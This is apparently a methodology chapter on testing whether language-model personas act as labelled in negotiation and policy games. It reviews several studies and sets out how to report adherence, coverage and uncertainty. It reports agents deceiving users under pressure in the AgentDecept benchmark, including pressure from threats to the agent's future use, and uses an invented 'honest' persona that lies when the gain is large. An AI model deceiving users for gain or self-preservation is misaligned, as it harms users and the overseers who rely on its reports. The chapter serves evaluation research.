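A persona can also behave as labelled in one position in a game and not in another. In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) studied this with the Dark Factor of Personality, a psychological measure of what selfish and exploitative traits have in common. They wrote persona descriptions for five levels of this factor. At level 1, the agent rarely harms others and puts fairness and cooperation before personal gain. At level 5, it "ruthlessly" pursues its own interests, will harm or manipulate others to do so, and may enjoy their suffering.

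Seventeen open models with 1 to 20 billion parameters played the Ultimatum Game with these personas, making over 400,000 decisions in total. In the game, the proposer suggests how to divide €40, and the responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. Proposers chose between an equal split and keeping €32 while offering €8. Responders always faced the €8 offer.

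| Persona level | Proposers offering an equal split | Responders accepting €8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least selfish) | 91% | 69% |
| 2 | 77% | 78% |
| 3 | 42% | 92% |
| 4 | 18% | 86% |
| 5 (most selfish) | 17% | 75% |

(The 78% follows from the published average of 80% across all levels.)

#### Proposers

On average, the proposers behaved as labelled. Among 4,166 people who played the same game in an earlier German study, equal offers by proposers fell less steeply, from 90% at the lowest level of the trait to 34% at the highest.

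The smooth decline in the table is an average over models that behaved very differently. Twelve of the 17 models made the selfish offer more than 99% of the time at the high levels. The overall rate of equal offers at level 5 was 17%, so the other five models must have offered an equal split in more than half of their runs. The most selfish label therefore worked almost perfectly in most models and poorly in the rest. In smaller tests, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 switched even more sharply, from 100% equal offers at levels 1 and 2 to none at levels 3 to 5.

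Ferraz and colleagues also compare the overall rates of equal offers, 49% for the models and 81% for people, and suggest that the models are more selfish by default. This doesn't follow, because the experiment assigned the models all five levels of selfishness equally often. The human average is close to the rate for the least selfish people, which implies that most participants were near the low end of the scale.

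The experiment didn't vary the proposer's incentives, though this would be easy. If responders always accept an equal split and accept the €8 offer with probability q, the selfish offer earns €32q on average and the equal one earns €20. The two offers earn the same when q = 20/32, or 62.5%. A selfish proposer who knows q should therefore offer an equal split if it is 50% and €8 if it is 80%. A level 5 agent that made the selfish offer at both values would be following a stereotype of selfishness, because at 50% it would earn less on average than by splitting equally.

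#### Responders

The responders' results are harder to interpret. Ferraz and colleagues predicted that more selfish agents would accept the €8 more often. Acceptance rose with selfishness up to level 3 but then fell, and the most selfish agents accepted only 6.5 percentage points more often than the least selfish. A purely selfish responder should accept every time, because €8 is better than nothing for an agent that maximises its own payoff.

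The paper suggests that safety training may make models resist the most selfish descriptions. Another possible explanation is the wording of level 5. An agent that enjoys other people's suffering might give up €8 to cost the proposer €32. The label would then have worked, but by producing spite instead of greed. A researcher could check this with a version in which rejecting the offer costs only the responder, because a spiteful agent would then have no reason to reject.

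Level 1 is also ambiguous. An agent that values fairness might reject an unfair offer, while one that avoids harming others should accept it, since rejecting would cost the proposer €32. The responder's decision is a poor test of these labels because there is no clear prediction at either end of the scale.

Even the human comparison is uncertain, because the paper's introduction says that people with higher levels of the trait accepted unfair offers more often, but its analysis of the same data shows that they accepted them less often.

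Averaging across models also makes responders look less responsive to the persona than they were. Five models accepted every offer at every persona level. In others, the persona had a considerable effect, but the direction differed between models. The persona level on its own explained only 4% of the variation in responders' choices, while differences between models in its effect explained another 26%.

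The agents' written justifications changed much more consistently. From level 1 to level 5, the share mentioning "fairness" fell from 89% to 9%, and the share mentioning "gain" rose from 30% to 73%, with similar trends in both positions. Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the persona changed what responders said but not what they did, which is a good reason not to accept talk in character as evidence of a persona's effect. But accepting €8 is compatible with both kinds of talk, since an agent may accept either to cooperate or to get the money. The prompt also asked for the decision before the justification, so the model may have made up the justifications afterwards.

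In a further test on five of the models, the descriptions tied each level of selfishness to the decision itself. The most selfish responders were told that taking €8 is objectively better than taking nothing, and the least selfish were told that unfair treatment compels them to respond even at a cost. The average correlation between selfishness and acceptance rose from −0.29 to +0.46. This shows that the models could produce the predicted pattern, but the new descriptions nearly told them whether to accept. The new descriptions also moved every model's overall acceptance rate further from the human rate.

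### Greedy strategies and moderate outcomes

An agent can also choose a strategy that matches its label and still act too moderately. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) gave each player in an Ultimatum Game a greedy, fair or selfless persona. The players had up to five rounds to agree on how to divide $10, and both got nothing if they failed. The researchers ran 2,700 games, ten for each combination of six models, nine persona pairings and five styles of reasoning.

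Before making an offer, the proposer chose a strategy from a list that ran from "very greedily" to "very generously". Yadav and colleagues also set a norm for each persona, based on earlier experiments with people. A greedy proposer should ask for at least 70% of the money in its first offer, a fair one for 50%, and a selfless one for 30% or less. A greedy responder should accept no less than 60%.

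The agents almost always chose a strategy that matched their persona, but the greedy and selfless agents did not fully follow their norms in the amounts they offered. Scoring only the chosen strategy would have shown nearly perfect adherence. Choosing "greedily" from a list is closer to repeating a label than to acting on it, because the money depends on the amount offered.

Yadav and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences makes models behave less extremely. Another possible explanation for the shortfall is that the model counts 60% as a greedy demand. The researcher could test this by asking the model, in separate runs, what share a greedy person would ask for. If it answers 80% but its greedy agents ask for 60%, its definition of greed does not explain the shortfall.

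Another problem with the responder's norm is that it applies to the final deal, which depends on both players. When both players were greedy, they reached agreement in 93.7% of games, and in every one of those deals at least one greedy player got half the money or less. That can be in character, because a player that cares only about money should accept a small share in the last round rather than get nothing. First offers are therefore better evidence of a persona than final deals.

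The original version of the paper also contained an error that is easy to make in a study of adherence. When analysing whether agents did better by sticking to their persona's strategy, the researchers included combinations of persona and strategy that never occurred. They published a correction without those combinations in October 2026. In the corrected analysis, strategies matching the persona brought agents closer to the norms in nearly all cases. When agents almost never depart from a strategy, there are few departures to compare with adherence.

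### Stakeholders in a climate game

Stakeholder personas are harder to test, because a role such as "industrialist" implies several aims. In the policy games of Manoranjan and Gaikwad, the industrialist chooses whether to pollute, the government whether to regulate, the activist whether to campaign, and the citizens whether to buy green or cheap products. The four agents decide without seeing each other's choices, and those choices can combine in 16 ways.

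The experiment gave agents either a stakeholder persona or a neutral prompt, crossed with either the full payoff table or only a story about the situation. The most revealing scenarios are the 12 in which the payoffs favour the outcome labelled "Tragedy of the Commons" in the paper, where the industrialist pollutes, nobody regulates or campaigns, and the citizens buy cheap products. The results table covers 60 runs per model in each condition.

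| Model | All four act green: personas, payoffs hidden | All four act green: personas, payoffs visible | Equilibrium: personas, payoffs visible | Equilibrium: neutral prompt, payoffs visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28% | 0% | 0% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32% | 0% | 0% | 90% |

Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that the personas overrode the incentives, because no model reached equilibrium with personas even when it could see every payoff. But the second column points to a weaker conclusion. When the payoffs became visible, the runs in which all four agents acted green disappeared, although the personas were still there. The incentives must have changed at least one agent's behaviour. (A pooled table in the same paper implies fewer all-green runs for the Qwen models with hidden payoffs, so the results for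 Llama and Mistral are the safer evidence.)

All 240 runs with personas and visible payoffs ended in a mixture, with at least one agent taking the green action and at least one not taking it.

#### What a joint outcome hides

Equilibrium requires all four agents to follow their payoffs, so one agent that never does so brings the rate to zero. The activist is an obvious candidate. Its persona prompt includes coordinating "civil society pressure for ambitious climate action" and the risk of losing momentum through silence, but its payoff is higher if it does not campaign. If the activist always campaigned, as its label implies, and the other three always followed their payoffs, the experiment would record 0% equilibrium.

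The same 0% could come from four agents that each follow their payoffs a third of the time. If their choices were independent, all four would do so in only about 1% of runs. Four independent agents that each followed their payoffs about 90% of the time would produce Qwen2.5-7B's 65%. A joint rate therefore exaggerates small departures by individual agents and doesn't show which agents made them.

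Deciding between these explanations requires the action rate for each role, but the published results count joint outcomes. The closest figure shows that models with personas made the green choice 20% to 59% of the time, but it doesn't separate the roles. Its caption also lists the Qwen models as having the higher rates, whereas the paper's table of outcomes shows higher rates for Llama and Mistral.

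Published explanations from two Qwen2.5-7B agents with the industrialist persona give some indication of how individual agents chose. With hidden payoffs, one agent said that polluting would be more profitable in the short term but chose clean production, citing its role and "corporate responsibility". With visible payoffs, the other cited the higher numbers for polluting and polluted. Two selected examples can't show how often agents made these choices, but they are consistent with the disappearance of the all-green runs and suggest that the industrialist persona did not stop the model from choosing the higher payoff when payoffs were visible.

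The industrialist's persona is also a weak test of identity against incentives. Its description includes a preference for "profitability and flexibility" and a risk that scandals could invite harsh regulation. Polluting for a large profit is consistent with most of that description. The activist's persona conflicts with the payoffs much more clearly, so pooling the two roles mixes a strong test with a weak one.

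#### Whether Qwen followed the payoffs

The Qwen models' results of 65% and 90% suggest that they could follow payoffs once the stakeholder text was removed. The other 41 scenarios make this less certain. Their payoffs favour coordinated green action, so an agent that follows payoffs should do well there too. With the neutral prompt and visible payoffs, Qwen2.5-32B reached equilibrium in 16.6% of runs, compared with 96.1% when the payoffs were hidden. Qwen2.5-7B reached it in 52.7%, compared with 95.6%.

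The neutral prompt may have made Qwen2.5-32B favour the polluting and cheap options, whatever the payoffs. That preference would match the equilibrium in the 12 scenarios and miss it in the 41, whereas the personas' preference for green options did the reverse. The green action may also benefit some agents only if the others choose it too, and each agent may not have expected them to. Action rates by role would also help here.

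The paper labels outcomes inconsistently, which adds to the uncertainty. Its detailed table of outcomes lists no Tragedy outcomes in any condition, including those for which the text reports 65% and 90%. Another table counts every equilibrium in the 12 scenarios as a Tragedy, so the two percentages are, strictly, the rates at which the Qwen models reached an equilibrium.

The neutral prompt removed the persona, pointed agents to the payoffs and replaced role names with "Player i". The paper's appendix also describes an instruction to reason about the Nash equilibrium. It would be cleaner to compare the standard persona with the variant that adds an instruction to maximise the payoff, because nothing else differs between them. Wording mattered in this game, since the seven persona wordings that Manoranjan and Gaikwad tried produced between 2.2 and 2.4 different outcomes per scenario on average.

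#### Testing one role at a time

The simplest fix is to record each agent's action and compare it with two predictions, one from the persona's written rule and one from the payoffs. The researcher can also replace three of the agents with fixed moves and tell the remaining agent what those moves are. The researcher then knows which action gives that agent the highest payoff, and no other agent's mistake can affect the score.

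She can then vary how many points a persona loses by acting in role. In the paper's debt-crisis scenario, polluting earns the industrialist 9.5 points and clean production earns 3 if the other three act green. If the other three do the opposite, the payoffs are 15 and −0.5. A payoff maximiser would need a bonus of more than 6.5 points to switch to clean production in the first case and more than 15.5 in the second. An industrialist persona that switches near both values is following its payoffs. One that produces cleanly without a bonus is following some idea of what a responsible industrialist does, and the more points it gives up, the more strongly it follows that idea.

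For the activist, the researcher would add a bonus for staying silent and raise it until the agent stops campaigning. One activist might give up for 1 point while another still campaigns when offered 50, but both would campaign in a game with a single payoff table where silence earns only slightly more than campaigning.

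## Analysing results and reporting coverage

A full test of one persona in the reporting game covers 275 conditions, each run 20 times with each of three wordings of the persona, for a total of 16,500 runs. The researcher should leave the average adherence rate until last. It gives every condition equal weight, so a persona can fail in the conditions she cares about without lowering the average much.

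### From single conditions to the average

Suppose a model with an "honest" persona always files a true report in 261 of the 275 conditions and always files a false one in the other 14. Its average adherence rate would be 94.9%.

The researcher should first look at the adherence rate in each condition. The persona fails in 14 of the 15 conditions that combine a gain of 160 points, the largest in the grid, with a detection probability of 0.2 or less. It fails in no other condition, so it nearly always fails when a lie would gain the most and probably go undetected. A lie gains more than 110 points on average in all 14 of those conditions and in none of the other 261. A company that wanted an honest sales agent would worry most about those 14 conditions.

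Next, she should report the worst condition and its settings. Here the adherence rate is 0% in 14 conditions, so the failure is not in doubt. When results are noisier, the lowest of 275 rates may be low partly by chance, so she should run that condition again and report the rate from the new runs.

The third step is to compare each condition with the no-persona baseline. Suppose the bare model lies whenever a lie gains more than 50 points on average, which happens in 43 conditions. The persona made the model honest in 29 of these, and in the other 14 the model lied with or without it. In the remaining 232 conditions, the bare model also told the truth, so the honesty there can't be attributed to the persona. Small differences can arise by chance. If the persona agent told the truth in 20 of 20 runs and the bare model in 16 of 20, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur by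 chance about 11% of the time.

A baseline can also show that a persona had no effect on some measure. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) prompted five models to play students with high, moderate or low levels of traits related to ADHD. On a self-report scale from 0 to 36, the "moderate" students averaged 18.0 and students with no stated traits averaged 18.2. When three of the five models rated the students' written accounts of a school day, the "moderate" students scored 16.6 and those with no stated traits scored 4.4. However, the task instructions for the "moderate" students included showing how ADHD affected them, while the instructions for those with no stated traits did not mention ADHD, which may explain part of the gap.

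The fourth step is to analyse the incentive response. An honest persona should have none. The table shows when each agent in the invented example lies, given a fine of 40 points.

| Gain | Payoff maximiser lies at | Bare model lies at | "Honest" persona lies at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | p = 0 to 0.1 | Never | Never |
| 40 | p = 0 to 0.4 | Never | Never |
| 80 | p = 0 to 0.6 | p = 0 to 0.2 | Never |
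| 160 | p = 0 to 0.7 | p = 0 to 0.5 | p = 0 to 0.2 |

The persona made the model less responsive to incentives, but the model still responds when the stakes are high enough. This finding is much more useful than the 94.9% figure because we can use it to predict what would happen with a gain of 320 points.

The researcher reports the average adherence rate last, along with the conditions it covers. If the grid had included a gain of 320 points, and the agent still lied whenever a lie gained more than 110 points on average, its average adherence rate would have been 86.4%. The agent would behave by the same rule, but the grid would contain more conditions that tempt it to lie. Reporting the average over the discriminating conditions alone also helps. A lie has the higher average payoff in 132 of the 275 conditions, and the persona tells the truth in 118 of those, or 89.4%.

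### When the averages match

Researchers often check simulated people by comparing their average behaviour with a human or other reference value. Nakajima (2026), in *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, shows that this can establish little about how simulated people respond to incentives. Nakajima gave GPT-4.1 sixteen one-sentence personas, which varied in age and in whether the person was agreeable or competitive, patient or impulsive, and risk-averse or risk-seeking. The agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with either a 10% or a 90% chance of another round. Nakajima worded each chance in two ways, which made four conditions.

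The preregistered check required average first-round cooperation to fall between 36% and 63%. Three of the four conditions passed, and the fourth missed that range by 1.1 percentage points.

| Wording | Cooperation at a 10% chance of another round | Cooperation at a 90% chance | Difference (percentage points) | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 34.9% | 43.2% | +8.3 | −17.1 to +33.0 |
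| Second | 42.7% | 50.5% | +7.8 | −18.1 to +33.0 |

Cooperating makes more sense when the game will probably continue, because a betrayed partner can retaliate. So the difference in cooperation between games that are more and less likely to continue matters most for judging whether the agents respond to incentives. The study estimates this difference so imprecisely that the intervals are consistent with a large rise in cooperation, no change, or a substantial fall.

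The check couldn't settle this because two averages that can each lie anywhere between 36% and 63% can differ by anything from −27 to +27 percentage points. A panel of agents that responded in the wrong direction could still pass. Matching both reference averages exactly would determine the difference.

The average was also a poor description of most personas. In the condition with 34.9% cooperation, the eight personas that Nakajima had classed in advance as leaning towards cooperation cooperated 61.5% of the time, while the other eight cooperated 8.3% of the time. A different mix of personas would have produced a different average, even if each persona had behaved the same way.

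One persona seemed to respond strongly, with its cooperation rising from 33.3% to 75.0% when another round became likely. But under the original rule, a pass by any of 32 combinations of persona and wording would have counted as a finding. After outside reviewers pointed this out, Nakajima recalculated how often chance would produce a best result that large. One method gave 5.9% and another 4.3%. The strictest method excluded the persona from consideration, but with only six games per persona in each condition, it could not have given a figure below 7.5% for any result. Nakajima now treats this persona as a candidate for a new experiment, which seems right.

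### What a number of runs can support

Suppose an "honest" agent tells the truth in all of its runs in one condition. If it really lies with probability f, the chance of seeing no lies in n independent runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If an agent tells no lies in 20 runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its lying rate is 13.9%, so it could still lie about one time in eight. The bound falls below 5% after 59 runs without a lie and below 1% after 299. A single lie in 20 runs raises it to 21.6%.

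These bounds apply to one condition at a time. If an agent tells the truth in all 20 runs in each of the 275 conditions, then for 95% confidence about all of them together, a standard correction raises the bound on the lie rate to 35% in each. This is a bound on the worst condition, and the average lie rate would be far lower.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, but nearly identical answers at a low temperature are not independent. Nakajima counted each two-player game as one observation because players in the same game may not behave independently.

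*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) is a framework for testing agents whose behaviour varies between runs, and its verdicts account for the uncertainty this causes. The tester sets a required pass rate and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the agent's true rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. With a required rate of 85%, the result for an agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs and a pass after 200. Even 20 successes out of 20 would be inconclusive, because the interval reaches down to 84%. A set of tests passes only if every test in it passes, which protects against a good average hiding poor results in one condition.

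How a researcher distributes her runs across conditions determines which lie rate she can bound. If the agent reports truthfully in all 60 runs of one condition, she can say with 95% confidence that it lies less than 4.9% of the time in that condition, but she learns nothing about the others. If she runs 60 randomly drawn conditions once each and every report is true, she gets the same 4.9% bound on the average lie rate over the whole grid.

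That average can miss a small group of conditions in which the agent always lies. A random sample of 60 conditions would probably catch the persona with 14 failing conditions. But if the agent lied only in the five conditions with a gain of 160 points and no chance of detection, the sample would miss all five about 29% of the time, and the researcher would see a perfect score. She can avoid this by adding those five conditions to the sample by hand and reporting them separately, so that they don't distort the estimated average.

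### Runs without a verdict

Some runs produce no clear result, and how researchers count them can change a comparison between agents. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) handle this carefully in *AgentDecept*. Their agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps for email, shopping and payments under pressure, such as a corrupted file or an instruction from an authority that conflicts with the user's request. A judge model then compares what the agent told the user with a log of what the agent saw and did.

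The judge reviews each run three times, and at least two reviews must agree for the run to count as deceptive (D) or not deceptive (N). The researchers count the remaining runs in three separate categories: uncertain, unavailable because evidence is missing, and judge error. They never treat missing evidence as a sign of honesty. They publish the deception rate, D/(D + N), alongside "decisive coverage", the share of all runs judged deceptive or not deceptive.

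The table gives both figures for five of the nine models. The last column shows the range of possible deception rates over all 477 runs, from the rate if every undecided run was honest to the rate if every one was deceptive.

| Model | Decisive coverage | Deception rate | Possible range over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% to 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 84.9% | 1.7% | 1.5% to 16.6% |
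| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97.7% | 2.1% | 2.1% to 4.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 15.0% | 13.0% to 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.2% | 24.8% | 23.9% to 27.7% |

The extremes are unlikely, but they show which comparisons are reliable. GPT-6 Astra has a slightly lower deception rate than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but 72 of its runs have no verdict, compared with 11 for DeepSeek. If even a few more of Astra's undecided runs were deceptive, the two models' order would reverse. Claude Opus 5 clearly did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro whatever the undecided runs contained.

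Zhang and colleagues also built the 477 runs from 257 original tasks, so some runs are variants of the same task. The upper bound on Claude Opus 5's deception rate is 0.6% if all 472 of its decided runs are treated as independent, but closer to 1.2% if variants of the same task tend to produce the same behaviour.

The mix of pressures affects the overall rate too. Authority directives make up 190 of the 477 variants, while only 14 involve a threat to the agent's own future use. An agent that deceived the user in all 14 and nowhere else would have an overall rate of 2.9%.

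An agent may never encounter the condition assigned to its run. In a follow-up test, the researchers scheduled an authority notice for the fifteenth turn, but Gemini 3.8 Flash received it in only 9 of 24 runs because it often finished before then. In four of the six runs judged deceptive in that test, the agent had never received the notice. Researchers can use delivery logs to exclude runs without the notice from the count for that condition.

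### Coverage and its denominator

Coverage is the part of a stated space of conditions that the researcher actually tested. Reporting it for a persona test takes four counts. Suppose a researcher defines 275 conditions and runs a random sample of 60. Three of those produce too many refusals or unreadable answers to score, which leaves 57. In 27 of these, an honest agent and a payoff maximiser should act differently. Reporting that 27 of 275 conditions could have exposed an agent that ignored the word "honest" is much more informative than reporting that 60 conditions were tested.

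Researchers should set the minimum number of valid runs before they see the results. Otherwise, they could drop a condition because the persona failed there, but report that they dropped it for bad scoring.

A coverage percentage alone means little because it depends on how finely the tester divides the grid. Four canonical cases cover 1.5% of the 275-condition grid, where p varies in steps of 0.1. With steps of 0.01, the grid has 2,525 conditions and the same four cases cover 0.16%. With only three levels of p, they cover 5.3%. The tester learns the same thing about the agent each time, so the ranges of the factors and the reasons for choosing the four cases are as important as the percentage.

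High coverage doesn't imply high adherence. A researcher who runs all 275 conditions has full coverage even if the persona fails in every one. An untested condition counts as neither a pass nor a failure, so "98.5% untested" is not a criticism of the persona.

Coverage should also include the wordings, models and dates. When Nakajima rephrased and moved one sentence about the chance of another round, GPT-4.1 without a persona went from cooperating in 0 of 40 first-round decisions to cooperating in 37 of 40. A coverage figure for the payoffs alone would leave out this factor. Dates are needed because a model's behaviour can change suddenly during a study, as Nakajima found for one model by repeating check prompts.

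Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues show why a claim about a persona should name the conditions behind it. In open conversations of nine turns, their "high" students' self-reports hardly moved, but observers' ratings of their traits fell by 4.0 points on the 36-point scale. When the other side of the conversation followed a script that kept returning to relevant situations, the ratings fell by only 0.1. "The persona is stable" is thus true of the scripted conversations and doubtful for the open ones. (The researchers note that a wandering conversation may simply give a student fewer chances to show the traits.)

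They advise researchers to report the specific conditions under which they established stability, and not to assume that a check at one level of a trait holds at the others. Their results support the second point, since self-reports varied almost three times as much for "moderate" students as for "high" ones. They analysed 4,962 of 5,000 planned single-response runs and 3,952 of 4,000 planned conversations, and attribute the missing ones to connection failures and unreadable answers.

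### Coverage by dimension, and combined scores

Bhardwaj divides an agent's test coverage into five dimensions.

| Dimension | What counts as covered | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Tools the agent used at least once | Tools available to it |
| Decision paths | Distinct sequences of actions | An estimate of how many sequences are possible |
| States | Distinct situations the agent reached | None; the score approaches 100% at a rate set by a constant |
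| Boundaries | Extreme input values tested | All the extreme values listed |
| Models | Language models tested | Models the agent is meant to support |

Separate dimensions show what kind of test is missing, but some of the percentages are more reliable than others. Bhardwaj estimates the number of possible paths with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. The estimate is d + f₁²/(2f₂), where d is the number of distinct paths seen, f₁ the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. If a tester has seen ten paths, four of them once and two of them twice, the estimate is 14 and coverage is 71%. If one more run reveals a new path, the estimate rises to 17.25 and coverage falls to 64%, although the tester now knows more. Bhardwaj acknowledges that path coverage can fall in this way.

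State coverage depends on a constant for how many distinct situations the tester expects. With 50 situations observed, coverage is 63% if the constant is 50 and 39% if it is 100.

Testing every level of every factor can also leave most combinations untested. In the reporting game, 11 well-chosen conditions can cover every level of p, G and F, which gives each factor 100% coverage, but they make up only 4% of the grid. A persona that lies only when the gain is large and the risk of detection is low could pass all 11. The researcher should therefore report how many combinations she ran as well as how many levels of each factor.

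Combining the dimensions into one score makes this worse. Bhardwaj's overall coverage is the geometric mean of the five, which multiplies them together and takes the fifth root. Bhardwaj's reason is that this penalises imbalance more than an ordinary average does, and it does give zero when any dimension is zero. But a test with full coverage of four dimensions and one model out of five still scores 72%, the same as a test with 72% in every dimension. The first tester needs to try four more models, while the second has gaps in every dimension, and a reader can't tell from the score which situation applies. The framework also lets the tester weight the dimensions, which is another choice that can raise the score.

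There is also little evidence that a higher score means a better test. Bhardwaj proposes that tests with more coverage find more faults, and states that the experiments confirm this. But the cited experiments mostly compare the models' output length, cost and response time, and do not compare how many faults test sets with different coverage found. It seems best to publish the separate counts and leave out the combined score.

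### Looking for what a test set left out

Researchers can calculate coverage only over a space they have defined, and their definition may leave out important situations. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) looks for such gaps in three safety benchmarks for agents that use tools such as email and payments.

The researchers first turned each benchmark's test cases into a short list of safety rules about what the agent must or must not do. A language model then worked out sequences of tool calls that could go wrong and wrote 500 new test cases for each environment. They added the rules to the agent's prompt one at a time and removed each case in which the agent then acted safely. The "uncovered rate" is the share of the new cases in which the agent still acted unsafely after all the rules had been added.

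The missing cases often involved ordinary but ambiguous requests. In one, the user asked the agent to answer an invoice email and use the payment link in that email. The agent answered the right email but took the link from a different, forwarded one. In most of the environments analysed, more than half of the remaining unsafe cases followed patterns that were not in the original benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues found that the share of unsafe patterns that existing benchmarks leave uncovered ranged from 5.6% to 78.0% across 12 environments and three older models. It was below 20% in 17 of the 36 combinations, so their summary that benchmarks leave more than 20% uncovered is too simple. In a further test with newer models, GPT-5's rate was between 6.6% and 13.4% in five environments.

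The uncovered rate also depends on the agent. In the health environment, it was 69.6% with GPT-4o mini and 18.2% with Llama 3.1 8B on the same benchmark. Gaps in a benchmark shouldn't depend on which model is tested, so the rate partly reflects how well each agent follows and generalises the rules. The rate also rose as the researchers generated more cases, then levelled off. They don't claim to have measured absolute completeness, because the number of possible unsafe situations is unlimited.

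Their results are good evidence that the benchmarks missed real failures, but they don't show what fraction of failures the benchmarks missed. The same approach could be used to test personas. After an honest persona passes the grid, the researcher could ask a model to write new stories with the same payoffs, such as one where the user tells the agent to "handle it however you think best", and check whether the persona still tells the truth. Any failures would show that the story should be added to the list of factors.

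### A reporting table and the claims it supports

This table reports the invented honest persona from the start of the section.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Persona rule | True report in every condition |
| Factor ranges | p from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1; G and F each 10, 20, 40, 80 or 160 points |
| Wordings and story | Three persona wordings; one story about a defective product, in English |
| Model and dates | Model A, fixed version, temperature 1; 3 to 5 March 2026 |
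| Conditions defined, run and validly scored | 275, 275 and 275 (minimum of 50 valid runs out of 60) |
| Discriminating conditions | 132 of 275 |
| Runs | 16,500 planned: 16,335 valid, 120 refusals, 45 unreadable |
| Adherence by condition | 100% in 261 conditions, 0% in 14 |
| Worst condition | 0% at G = 160, F = 10, p = 0; the same in 60 new runs |
| Difference from baseline | +100 percentage points in 29 conditions, none in 246 |
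| Incentive response | Lies when a lie gains more than about 110 points on average; the bare model lies above about 50 |
| Uncertainty | In each of the 261 conditions, a lie rate of up to about 5% remains possible, or 13% for all conditions together |
| Average adherence | 94.9% over all conditions; 89.4% over discriminating ones |

The four canonical cases described earlier have G = 10 and F = 30, so they are not part of this grid. A lie never gains more than 10 points in them, so this persona would have passed all four. A fifth case with the largest gain and no detection would have revealed its failure.

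The last table lists one claim that each kind of test supports and one that it does not. The first two rows show results a researcher might see from an agent that never lied during the test, and the supported claims in those rows hold with 95% confidence.

| Test and result | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Four canonical cases, 60 true reports out of 60 in each | "In each of these four conditions, the agent lies in less than 7% of runs." | "The agent is honest whatever it stands to gain." |
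| One run in each of 60 randomly drawn conditions, all true | "Averaged over the 275 conditions, the agent lies in less than 5% of runs." | "No condition in the grid makes the agent lie." |
| Full grid, 60 runs per condition, always lying in 14 conditions | "In this grid, the agent told the truth unless a lie gained more than about 110 points on average." | "The agent is 94.9% honest." |

Each supported claim applies only to the model version, wordings, story and dates that the researcher lists with it.
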